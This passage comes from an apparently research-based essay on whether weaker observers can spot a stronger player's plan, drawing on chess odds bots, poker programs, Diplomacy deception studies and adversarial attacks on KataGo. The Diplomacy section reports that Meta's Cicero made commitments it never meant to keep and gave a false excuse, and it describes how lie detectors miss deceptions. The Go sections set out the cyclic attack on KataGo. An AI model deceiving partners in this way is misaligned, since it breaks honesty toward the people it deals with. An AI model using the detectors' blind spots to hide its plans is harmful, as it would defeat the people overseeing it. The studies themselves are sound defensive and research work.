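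Trading pieces can help even a beginner. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 games of chess in their life, beat the Leela bot when it was missing both bishops and both knights. It took about 40 minutes and several attempts. The reader traded whenever possible, expecting that in a simple enough endgame they could check every one of Leela's moves for danger.

Strong players did much the same before the Leela bots existed. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds after losing the first game. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon writes that he gave up a pawn to exchange queens in the second game and a good bishop to exchange them in the third. He decided his best approach was "to simplify the position at all costs", even if this meant rejecting the strongest move. All five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem also came from simplifying into a winning endgame.

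Players disagree about blocked positions. Smerdon chose an opening that locked the centre with pawns, which left Komodo few tactical chances. Against Leela, Nakamura and ArnieChipmunk tried to avoid blocked positions because they make it harder to trade pieces. Kaufman noticed that the queen-for-knight bot often played for blocked positions, and that people then had to give back material to make progress. An observer who has learned to simplify against one stronger player may therefore simplify in the wrong way against another.

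Experience with the bot also helped. Xiong credited the many one-minute games he had played against the full queen-odds bot. ArnieChipmunk found an endgame that Leela kept entering with the same plan, which wasn't its best defence. He improved his play there over repeated attempts and finally won. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, he later did something similar with an old opening. He had exploited the bot's assumptions about human mistakes. But he could do this only because the bot repeated itself and he was free to lose hundreds of games, and he learned only how to handle particular positions.

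### Seeing the threat and failing to stop it

A player can notice the plan and still lose. In one of his rook-odds games, titotal saw that Stockfish's knight was threatening to attack his king and rook at once. He moved the rook to avoid this, but Stockfish could still win it with a knight check followed by a bishop move. Only one rook move would have kept his advantage. An experimenter who asked only whether he had seen the trap might count this as a success, because he had noticed the danger and identified one of the threats.

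ArnieChipmunk describes both kinds of failure. Against the queen-odds bot, he and his clubmates often saw a mating attack "way too late". In his knight-odds endgames, he knew he was winning but couldn't finish the game. A forum member who had played about 1,400 games against the bots kept falling for stalemate tricks, in which the losing side escapes with a draw because it has no legal move. With practice, the member became much better at watching for them.

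The losses in Jerusalem came mostly from deep tactics and seldom from obvious blunders. Players of that standard can usually find such tactics with enough time, but the bot created so many complications that people eventually missed something. The winners all played with at least 97 percent accuracy by Lichess's measure, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The bot often doesn't seem to need a plan too deep for its opponent to find, because it can keep setting solvable problems until the opponent makes a mistake.

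In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the programmer Christopher Whittington asked Kaufman whether he had filtered out the games that the bot won through simple tactics. Kaufman replied that this would be hard to do automatically. A player may make a simple blunder at the end only because they used up most of their time on earlier problems. Another may make one tactical mistake, remain well ahead, and then lose the advantage gradually. He said that at full queen odds, people usually lose only after a fairly obvious blunder, but not always.

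Two studies of ordinary games offer indirect evidence about what players notice. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined a Maia network with Stockfish's scores to predict strong players' moves. Among players rated over 3000 on Lichess, this raised the share of blitz moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. The engine scores helped most in positions where the move Maia ranked most likely failed tactically and the player avoided it. These players apparently calculate their way out of some traps, even at blitz. But Carlson selected those positions because the player had avoided the bad move, so we can't infer from them how often players fall for one.

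*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. In millions of human games, some of these positions consistently favoured White and others Black, after allowing for the players' ratings. The typical difference was only about two percentage points in White's score, but it reappeared when Park compared separate groups of players. An engine with a good model of people could therefore gain a small advantage without playing a move that Stockfish would rate as inferior.

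The side that did worse in those positions also spent longer thinking. Perhaps players sense that a position is difficult before they can say why, or they may be less familiar with it than their opponents. Park also warns that people who choose an opening may be unusually good at it, so the position may not cause the difference in results.

Search-contempt would allow a more direct test. The engine could flag each move whose value depends on a likely human mistake, and an experimenter could stop the game there. Before moving, the player would say whether anything looked wrong and what the bot was threatening. Comparing these answers with the player's next move would show how often people miss the trap and how often they see it but still choose the wrong reply.

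## When information is hidden: poker and Diplomacy

In chess, an observer who could search far enough would find the opponent's plan on the board. In poker and Diplomacy, an observer with unlimited time to search could still be unsure what a stronger player was doing. Poker players keep their cards face down, and Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once.

### What a single bet reveals

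Kroer and Sandholm (2020) point out in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* that a poker player whose bets follow the quality of the cards reveals too much. If the player bet only with good hands, the opponent would fold, or give up the hand, at every bet. A sound strategy is therefore to make the same bet with some weak hands as with strong ones.

In an invented example, the pot holds one chip. The bettor has a hand that is sure to win half the time and one that is sure to lose the other half. After a one-chip bet, the opponent can fold or can call, which means matching the bet to see the cards. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, a call wins two chips with probability b and otherwise loses one, so on average it is worth

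2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

This is zero when a third of the bets are bluffs, which happens if the bettor bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones. Even an opponent who knew this strategy perfectly would know only that any given bet had a one-in-three chance of being a bluff.

A bettor who bluffs more often than this loses money to an opponent who always calls, but the opponent first has to notice. Suppose we want the observed share of bluffs to be two standard errors above a third, the same standard as for the weak chess judges. The opponent must then see the cards behind

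n = 4b(1 − b) / (b − 1/3)²

bets. The last column below assumes that the opponent calls half the time, the rate at which bluffing breaks even.

| Share of bets that are bluffs | Gain from always calling, in chips per bet | Bets to see | Hands to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 36 | 72 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 216 | about 520 |
| 36% | 0.08 | about 1,300 | about 3,300 |

An opponent who knows that half the hands are strong can take a shortcut and count how often the bettor bets, without seeing any cards. If 40 percent of the bets are bluffs, the bettor bets on 83 hands in 100 instead of 75, and about 80 hands are enough to notice the difference. Real poker would take many more hands, because hands vary in strength and the same situation seldom comes up twice.

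### A player who looks k steps ahead

Kroer and Sandholm asked how much a fully rational player can win from an opponent who looks only k steps ahead. In their model, the short-sighted player knows which positions it might be in but can't tell them apart. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set. At each information set I, the player picks the action a with the highest value of

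Σ_s P(s | I) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

Here s runs over the positions in I, s′ runs over the positions k steps later, and h is the player's evaluation function. The player expects to choose its best moves during those k steps.

The probabilities already include the rational player's strategy, so the short-sighted player knows how often its opponent bluffs. Any losses come from its search horizon and evaluation. The rational player has to know h, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that it may lose if it is wrong about h.

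The model was tested on two small games, Kuhn poker and KJ. Kuhn poker has three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, there is a single round of betting, and the higher card wins. KJ has two kings and two jacks, and there is a second round of betting after a card is turned face up.

Kroer and Sandholm first gave the short-sighted player exact evaluations, equal to each position's average result in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In Kuhn poker, the rational player could still exploit an opponent who looked one step ahead, but an opponent who looked two steps ahead did as well as a perfect player. They then added random errors to the evaluations, with at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In Kuhn poker, the short-sighted player's losses grew steadily with the size of the errors at both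 depths.

In KJ, one-step lookahead did significantly worse than two-step lookahead when the errors were small and about the same when they were large. An earlier version of the paper, Kroer and Sandholm (2015), instead reported a "lookahead pathology", in which looking further ahead made the player worse off. The KJ results are therefore weak evidence about whether an extra step helps.

The earlier version also proves that exact values are not enough in general. The tree below follows the proof's construction, with invented numbers to show the stronger player's gain.

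```
Stronger player chooses
├─ Play the ordinary game                 a small gain
└─ Enter a side branch: observer chooses
   ├─ Stop                                0
   └─ Go on: stronger player chooses
      ├─ One action                       −100
      └─ The other action                 +100
```

In one equilibrium, the stronger player never enters the side branch. If it did, the observer would stop there, and if the observer went on instead, the stronger player would choose −100 for itself. That last choice is absurd, but it doesn't lower the stronger player's payoff because play never reaches it. The exact equilibrium value of the last position is therefore −100. If the stronger player does enter the branch, an observer who looks one step ahead sees −100 for the opponent and goes on, and the stronger player then takes +100. A larger side branch can mislead an observer with any fixed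 lookahead in the same way.

The observer could avoid this problem by using values that assume sensible play in every position, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. But in games with hidden information, even those values can omit information a player needs.

### Letting the opponent choose at the horizon

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this way, every choice is worth zero on average. A program that looks one step ahead therefore rates all three choices equally and may play rock every time, which loses to an opponent who notices and switches to paper.

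In their solution, the program lets the opponent choose at the search horizon from several strategies for the rest of the game, rather than assigning one value to each position there. It assumes the opponent will pick the most damaging strategy. The opponent must pick the same strategy in all the positions it can't tell apart, since otherwise it would be using information it doesn't have.

Suppose the program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average result is then

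- p − 2s if the opponent plays rock
- 2s − r if the opponent plays paper
- 2r − 2p if the opponent plays scissors

These are all non-negative only if p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p, so r, p and 2s must be equal. That gives r = 40%, p = 40% and s = 20%. The program finds the right strategy without predicting what this opponent will do.

Brown and colleagues proved that if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from, the result is part of an equilibrium of the whole game. Their poker program, Modicum, needed only a few in practice, giving the opponent ten at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. The four were the opponent's expected strategy and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Modicum played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against two earlier champion programs. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the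 big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Version of the program | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| No search during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with a choice of strategies | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

The ranges against Slumbot overlap, so better evidence that the choice matters comes from a test in a smaller version of poker, where Brown and colleagues could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. With one value per position, searching for a reply to an unfamiliar bet did worse than treating it as a familiar one. With 16 values, searching did almost as well as if the program had planned for that bet from the start.

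Kroer and Sandholm describe Brown and colleagues' method as the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to beat the best human players at no-limit hold'em with more than two players. Search-contempt, which the Leela odds bots use, does the opposite by freezing the opponent's replies to exploit them. A player using Brown and colleagues' method can be safe from a plan it never identifies, so good results against a stronger opponent don't show that the player foresaw the opponent's plan.

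### A short-sighted tester

A tester with very little lookahead can expose serious weaknesses if it has access to the other player's strategy. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested strong poker programs with a method they called local best response. It works as follows:

1. The tester starts by treating every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely.
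2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted this way with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. At its own turn, it picks the action with the best average result, assuming that nobody bets again unless the program folds at once.

The tester looks only one action ahead, but it won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each competition program. A player who folded every hand would lose 0.75. Yet the matches between the top three programs in the 2016 competition were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, and those results gave no sign of such large weaknesses. One of the programs, Act1, lost to Slumbot in the competition but was harder for the tester to exploit.

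The programs had simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to how the programs grouped hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes more of the losses to how the programs converted unfamiliar bets into familiar ones.

The tester won much more when it waited to bet. Against a 2013 program from the University of Alberta, it won 619 when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it only called in the first two rounds. Betting early had either made the program fold before putting much money in the pot or committed the tester before it had learned enough.

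The method can also miss a weakness completely. One program treated every hand separately but considered only a few bet sizes. When the tester used only those sizes, it lost 536, but a perfect opponent limited to the same sizes would have won 90. When the tester used other bet sizes, it won 2,403. Failing to beat a program is therefore poor evidence that the program has no weakness.

Step 2 would be much harder for an opponent at the table. The tester can check what the program would do with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, but a human opponent sees only one action and often never learns which cards the program held.

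### What the professionals noticed in Libratus

In January 2017, four poker professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals lost by 0.147 big blinds per hand, plus or minus 0.077, according to Brown and colleagues. Even after that many hands, the margin of error was about half the size of the program's measured advantage.

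The professionals found weaknesses in Libratus. They studied together during the match, and according to Communications of the ACM, their basic strategy was to look for holes in the program's play. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm says that each night Libratus worked out which holes they had exploited and repaired the three most important. Its developers had designed it to do this by analysing its opponents' bet sizes, so the professionals helped the program remove a weakness by exploiting it.

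The professionals also seem to have noticed where Libratus was strongest. It recalculated its strategy during each hand once the hand was far enough along, and they began to bet more aggressively early on. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds.

Individual bets were harder to interpret. Dong Kim, who did best of the four, said in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that people usually choose between one or two bet sizes, while Libratus used perhaps 10 or 15. It used some of them in situations where he had previously thought they made no sense. Another player, Jimmy Chou, was most surprised by the program's daily improvement, and said in a video quoted by GeekWire that looking for weaknesses had been "taxing".

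If the situation in the invented bluffing example came up once in 100 hands, and Libratus bluffed there 40 percent of the time instead of a third, the four players would have needed about 52,000 hands to be reasonably sure of the difference. Together they played about 6,000 hands a day, so this would have taken nearly nine days, during which the program could have changed its strategy eight times.

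### Signs before a betrayal

In Diplomacy, the hidden plan may be to betray an ally. Seven players each control a European power and try to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map. There are no dice, and the larger force wins each battle, so players need allies to support their units. But each player would prefer to win alone. A player who intends to attack an ally has to sound friendly until the orders are revealed.

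Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online Diplomacy games. They matched established friendships that ended in betrayal with friendships that had lasted as long but never ended in betrayal. They used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

Eventual betrayers were more positive and more polite than their victims, and wrote less about future plans. In the last season before the betrayal, they became even more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests. A simple classifier using such features was 57 percent accurate at identifying which friendships would end in betrayal, compared with 52 percent for always guessing that the friendship would last.

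Predicting when the betrayal would come was harder. In friendships that ended in betrayal, 14 percent of the seasons came immediately before it. The classifier found these seasons with an F1 score of 0.31, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of cases caught). A classifier that warned every season would have scored about 0.25. Of the false alarms, 39 percent were only slightly early, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

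Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier did better than the victims, who missed every betrayal. But the victims' perfect record of failure follows from how the researchers chose the cases. If a player had seen the attack coming and struck first, the game would not have counted as a betrayal of that player. The classifier also ignored the map, which a player would study for signs such as an ally's army on an undefended border.

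### Catching lies

To find out what players notice, an experimenter has to ask them during the game. Peskov and colleagues did this in 2020 with twelve games of Diplomacy. The sender of each message marked whether it was a lie, and the recipient marked whether it seemed like one. About 5 percent of the messages (842 of 17,289) were lies. A program that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players detected lies nearly as well as the recipients did, though neither did very well. In a later comparison, about a quarter of the messages the program flagged were lies, and it caught about a sixth of all the lies.

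Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, repeated the exercise in 24 games that included Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022 that negotiates in ordinary English. Cicero won 20 of the games. The human players sent each other 2,276 messages, of which 45 were lies. They suspected 162 messages and were right about five. Picking 162 at random would have caught about three.

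The players knew that some of their opponents were Cicero, and they became good at identifying which, with an F1 score of 0.81 by the end of a game. They also trusted it less, suspecting 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages to them, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. But Cicero seems to have been the more reliable partner. A program that compared promises with orders flagged broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. These rates are approximate, because only about half of the flagged commitments had really been broken.

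But Cicero does deceive people. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which it made commitments it never intended to keep. It also gave another player a false excuse involving a girlfriend after its servers failed for ten minutes.

Cicero's strength seems to have little to do with what it tells people. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. With the most useful form of communication, a copy gained about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A copy playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. An observer who caught every lie in the messages might therefore still not know why Cicero was winning.

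Part of the same team then used Cicero's judgement of positions to detect lies by people. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, describe a detector called CTRL-D, which looks for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose player j asks player i to make move â_i and promises to make move â_j in return. Player i had planned a_i, and j might make some other move, a_j. If u_i and u_j are Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do, the detector calculates

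- Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)
- Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)
- Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what i gains by accepting if j is honest. Switch is what i loses if j breaks the promise. Edge is what j gains if i accepts and j then makes the other move. A small neural network combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

The table compares CTRL-D with the human players of 2024 and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model tested on the same messages. For the last row, reviewers checked flagged messages from a much larger set of games against the orders that followed.

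| Who or what judged the messages | Share that were lies | Share of warnings that were right | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players, 2024 | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Llama, asked directly | 8% | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing promises with Cicero's predicted orders | 8% | 15% | 6.5% |
| CTRL-D | 8% | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D, larger set of games | Unknown, perhaps 5% | 73% | Unknown |

Llama caught 55 percent of the lies, but when asked directly, it called 45.5 percent of all messages deceptive, so guessing at random at the same rate would have caught nearly as many. It tended to treat any difference from Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A larger or more recent model might do better.

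CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and gave one false alarm. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal to evaluate. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), which also uses language models to detect lies in Diplomacy, gives an example of a lie that proposes no move. France tells England that Germany had been urging France to attack, when it was France that wanted the attack. CTRL-D would have no promised move to compare with an alternative.

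Its one false alarm was about a German proposal to Russia. Germany could have made a short-term gain by breaking its word but kept it. The three numbers measure whether a player would gain from a betrayal, and a player who would gain may still choose not to betray.

CTRL-D also examines only one turn of orders and relies on Cicero's evaluation for everything after that, much like the short-sighted player in Kroer and Sandholm's model. If an ally keeps every promise for several turns in order to attack later, CTRL-D has no broken promise to find until the turn of the attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector only on finished games, so they could not measure whether players would believe its warnings and change their orders.

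## Whether deeper search or better knowledge reveals the plan: Go, chess and checkers

In chess, Go and checkers, the whole board is visible, so an observer can miss a plan in only two ways. It may stop searching too early, and then more time or a faster computer would help. Or it may misjudge the positions that matter, in which case it needs better knowledge, and extra search may be wasted.

### What more search buys

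More search usually makes a player stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that without search, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 128 visits (samples its Monte Carlo tree search takes before each move), it was already superhuman, and with 4,096 it was much stronger than the best human players. In chess, faster hardware let minimax programs search deeper. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, consider this a key reason for Deep Blue's success.

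The gains can shrink as the search gets deeper. By 1994 the developers of Chinook, a checkers program that searched about 20 plies, thought it had little more to gain from depth. They looked for positions that the program badly misjudged because of a tactic just past its horizon. One kind of combination, in which a player gives up one checker to capture two, caused about half of these errors. The developers worked out in advance when the combination succeeds and stored the answers in a table. With the table and a few simpler patterns, Chinook made about 75 percent fewer major errors of this kind.

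### A loop of stones

Wang and colleagues found a weakness in the Go program KataGo that enormous amounts of search did not remove. They trained an attacker program only to beat KataGo. The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers restricted passing, it learned a second way to win.

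That method, the cyclic attack, uses a basic rule of Go. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a loop.
3. The attacker surrounds the loop from outside.
4. The attacker captures the loop, which usually decides the game.

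In one game, KataGo searched with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker started the small group at move 20 and began to surround the loop at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It didn't, and the game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

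KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99 percent for most of a game it lost. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo played under the passing restriction only in the first two rows. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 visits, and more visits did not help it, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

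In this case, the observer was far stronger than the attacker whose plan it missed. The attacker played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

### A billion visits

The win rates don't show how much search helps KataGo recognise the danger, because the attacker predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer loops when it searches more, for reasons unrelated to recognising the danger. To get around this, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and had it search that position again.

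| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from an early version of the attacker, trained against KataGo searching with no more than 256 visits. With further training against deeper search, the attacker set traps that took longer to close. In a sample of the early attacker's wins, it captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In the later attacker's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

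The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The distance to the capture can hardly explain this. Go players count each stone as a move, so 8.4 moves are 8.4 plies, and a search with a billion visits can follow a line much further. But most visits go to moves that the network rates highly, so if the network evaluates the loop as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it. Monte Carlo tree search missed shallow chess traps in a similar way in the 2010 experiments.

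David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge loops, which are very rare in normal games. The network may have learned to use nearby stones to judge whether a group is safe, which works for most groups but fails for a large loop.

People have no such difficulty once they know what to look for. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the method himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS. He also beat it when it started with nine extra stones, a handicap that would almost guarantee a professional the win. In one of his games, the bot could no longer save its loop at move 189, but it didn't resign until move 237. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other top Go programs.

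### Three attempts at a defence

The obvious remedy is to teach KataGo about loops. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

One defence was already part of KataGo's regular training. Since December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, had started from positions with loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers trained against the improved network won again.

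For another defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against that round's attacker. But it never learned to deal with loops in general, and it usually lost to the next attacker.

The remaining defence was to use a different kind of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained why it misjudged large loops. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans but had the same weakness.

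| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, "atari" version | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, "atari" version | 4,096 | 4% |
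| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the new gift attacker took 6 percent as much computing as training its victim, and training the new atari attacker took less than 5 percent. To a person, the cyclic attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to stop.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, thought the gift and atari attacks looked more like a horizon problem, with the collapse too many steps away for the network to detect. The results fit this suggestion fairly well, since the gift attack gets weaker as KataGo searches more, and the atari attack almost stops working when KataGo searches eight times as much.

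More search also helped against one of the other cyclic attacks. *Beyond the Board*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent to 27 percent when the network's search increased from 4,096 visits to 65,536. A missing concept and a short search can therefore both contribute to the same loss.

Because changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself seldom meets an opponent that builds loops on purpose. Since then, no one seems to have published a defence that stops newly trained attackers.

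### Slow plans and fortresses in chess

Chess players looked for similar weaknesses long before this. In the 1990s and early 2000s, some tried to beat programs with slow plans whose benefits lay beyond the program's search depth, with mixed results. Kasparov played this way when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and it took him away from his natural style.

A later program, AlphaZero, showed that a better evaluation can reveal a slow plan without a larger search. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) discusses a game in which AlphaZero was a pawn down against Stockfish 8 but evaluated its compensation as more than enough. Stockfish misevaluated two positions essential to the result, despite its much larger search. A single game doesn't show how often this happens.

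Fortresses are a harder test. A fortress is a position in which one side has much less material but the other cannot break through. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed an extreme example:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces besides the king | None | Queen, two rooks, three bishops |
| Pawns | Four | Five |

The pawns lock in Black's king, queen and rooks. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White draws by moving the king only between light squares.

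*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on variations of this position. With White's king in the centre, Stockfish rated White's position even worse than before, although the game was still a draw. Yet Datta points out in *CHESS#1244* that an engine playing White will find the right moves and draw.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a simpler fortress that modern Stockfish scores as winning for White. Stockfish corrects this score only when its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule applies. The rule lets a player claim a draw after 100 plies (fifty moves by each side) without a capture or pawn move. A person can recognize the draw without counting moves by seeing that White's rooks have no way in.

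Commenters on the post thought that the developers could fix this but had little reason to. The developers accept a change to Stockfish only if it passes a test of many games against other versions of the program. Fortresses are rare in those games, so the benefit of detecting them has not been worth the extra complexity. A known weakness can evidently remain for years when changes are tested for their effect on average strength.

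### A score that does not move

An engine's scores can give some warning of a fortress. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, reasoned that if a side is really winning, a deeper search should find more progress and the score should rise, whereas in a fortress the score should stay the same.

In one of their positions, White can win a queen for a knight, and all the leading programs of the time did so. Black's remaining pieces then form a fortress. The score in White's favour stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and slowly bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn.

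Guid and Bratko then ran two programs on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual. In every fortress, the scores hardly changed beyond some search depth. We can't tell from this how often a flat score indicates a fortress, because Guid and Bratko did not test a matching set of won positions.

Their own examples show that flat scores can mislead. In another position, the scores of the leading moves were just as flat, but White could win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. The program Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When the researchers made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it ranked the sacrifice first from 17 plies on. The normal search had treated the move as unpromising, so examining more moves helped after searching deeper along a few had failed.

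The score for the sacrifice also began to rise early, at depths between 2 and 10 plies, while the scores for the other moves stayed flat. Guid and Bratko suggest that when a program's score stays flat as it searches deeper, the program should look for a move whose score is rising, even if that score is still lower than the rest.

### Tinsley's warning

An experienced player can also detect a loss that a deep search misses. Marion Tinsley lost seven games of checkers in the last 45 years of his life. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) describes the tenth game of his 1990 exhibition match against the program Chinook. Schaeffer, who led Chinook's development, had just made its tenth move on the board when Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that".

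Chinook searched twenty moves ahead (Schaeffer's "moves" are apparently plies) and scored the position in its own favour. Several moves later its score had fallen to equality, then it favoured Tinsley, and finally the team resigned. Tinsley wrote afterwards that by move 11 he had seen to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost the game.

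Tinsley gave his warning before he had, by his own account, worked out the win. Schaeffer, who had watched many strong players, thought this kind of "sixth sense" came from experience. Tinsley had studied the game intensively since his youth and could recite games he had played in the 1940s.

The story shows that knowledge can replace forty plies of search, but Tinsley, who had that knowledge, was perhaps the best checkers player ever. It is also a single remark that turned out to be right, and we don't know whether he ever gave such a warning and was wrong. He was also the stronger player in the match, winning one game and drawing the other thirteen.

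Even Tinsley's judgement had limits. By 1994 Chinook had a database with the exact results of 148 billion endgame positions. At that year's US championship, Tinsley was trying to win an ending that the database showed to be a draw.

### When looking further makes the choice worse

Computer scientists first found lookahead pathology, where extra search does harm, around 1980 in minimax searches of artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, which found the problem most pronounced in games where:

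- each position offers many moves
- neighbouring positions have little in common
- the evaluation function has few distinct values

It was uncommon in real games, although some parts of chess showed it.

Guid and Bratko describe how Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated chess program of 2006, did worse with deeper search when it had to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. It won every game when it searched two plies, but at ten plies it failed to give checkmate within fifty moves in 19 games out of 100. At four plies or more, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, unless its search reached checkmate, so the scores did not favor moves that made progress. Later versions did not have the problem.

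Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can fail too. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When the player to move has a win, one move is guaranteed to keep it, and each other move loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. If γ is 0, no move is a mistake, and if γ is 1, only one move wins.

If the search samples the positions below a move evenly, their average value tells it less and less as it goes deeper. Suppose each position has b moves. It follows from Nguyen and Ramanujan's formulas that, d plies below a winning move and a losing one, the shares of positions that are still wins for the first player differ by

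k^d, where k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

With two moves per position and γ = 1, the gap halves at every ply:

| Plies below the move | Wins after the right move | Wins after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

At ply 0 the choice is obvious, but by ply 4 the two moves look almost equally bad, even though the search has evaluated every position correctly.

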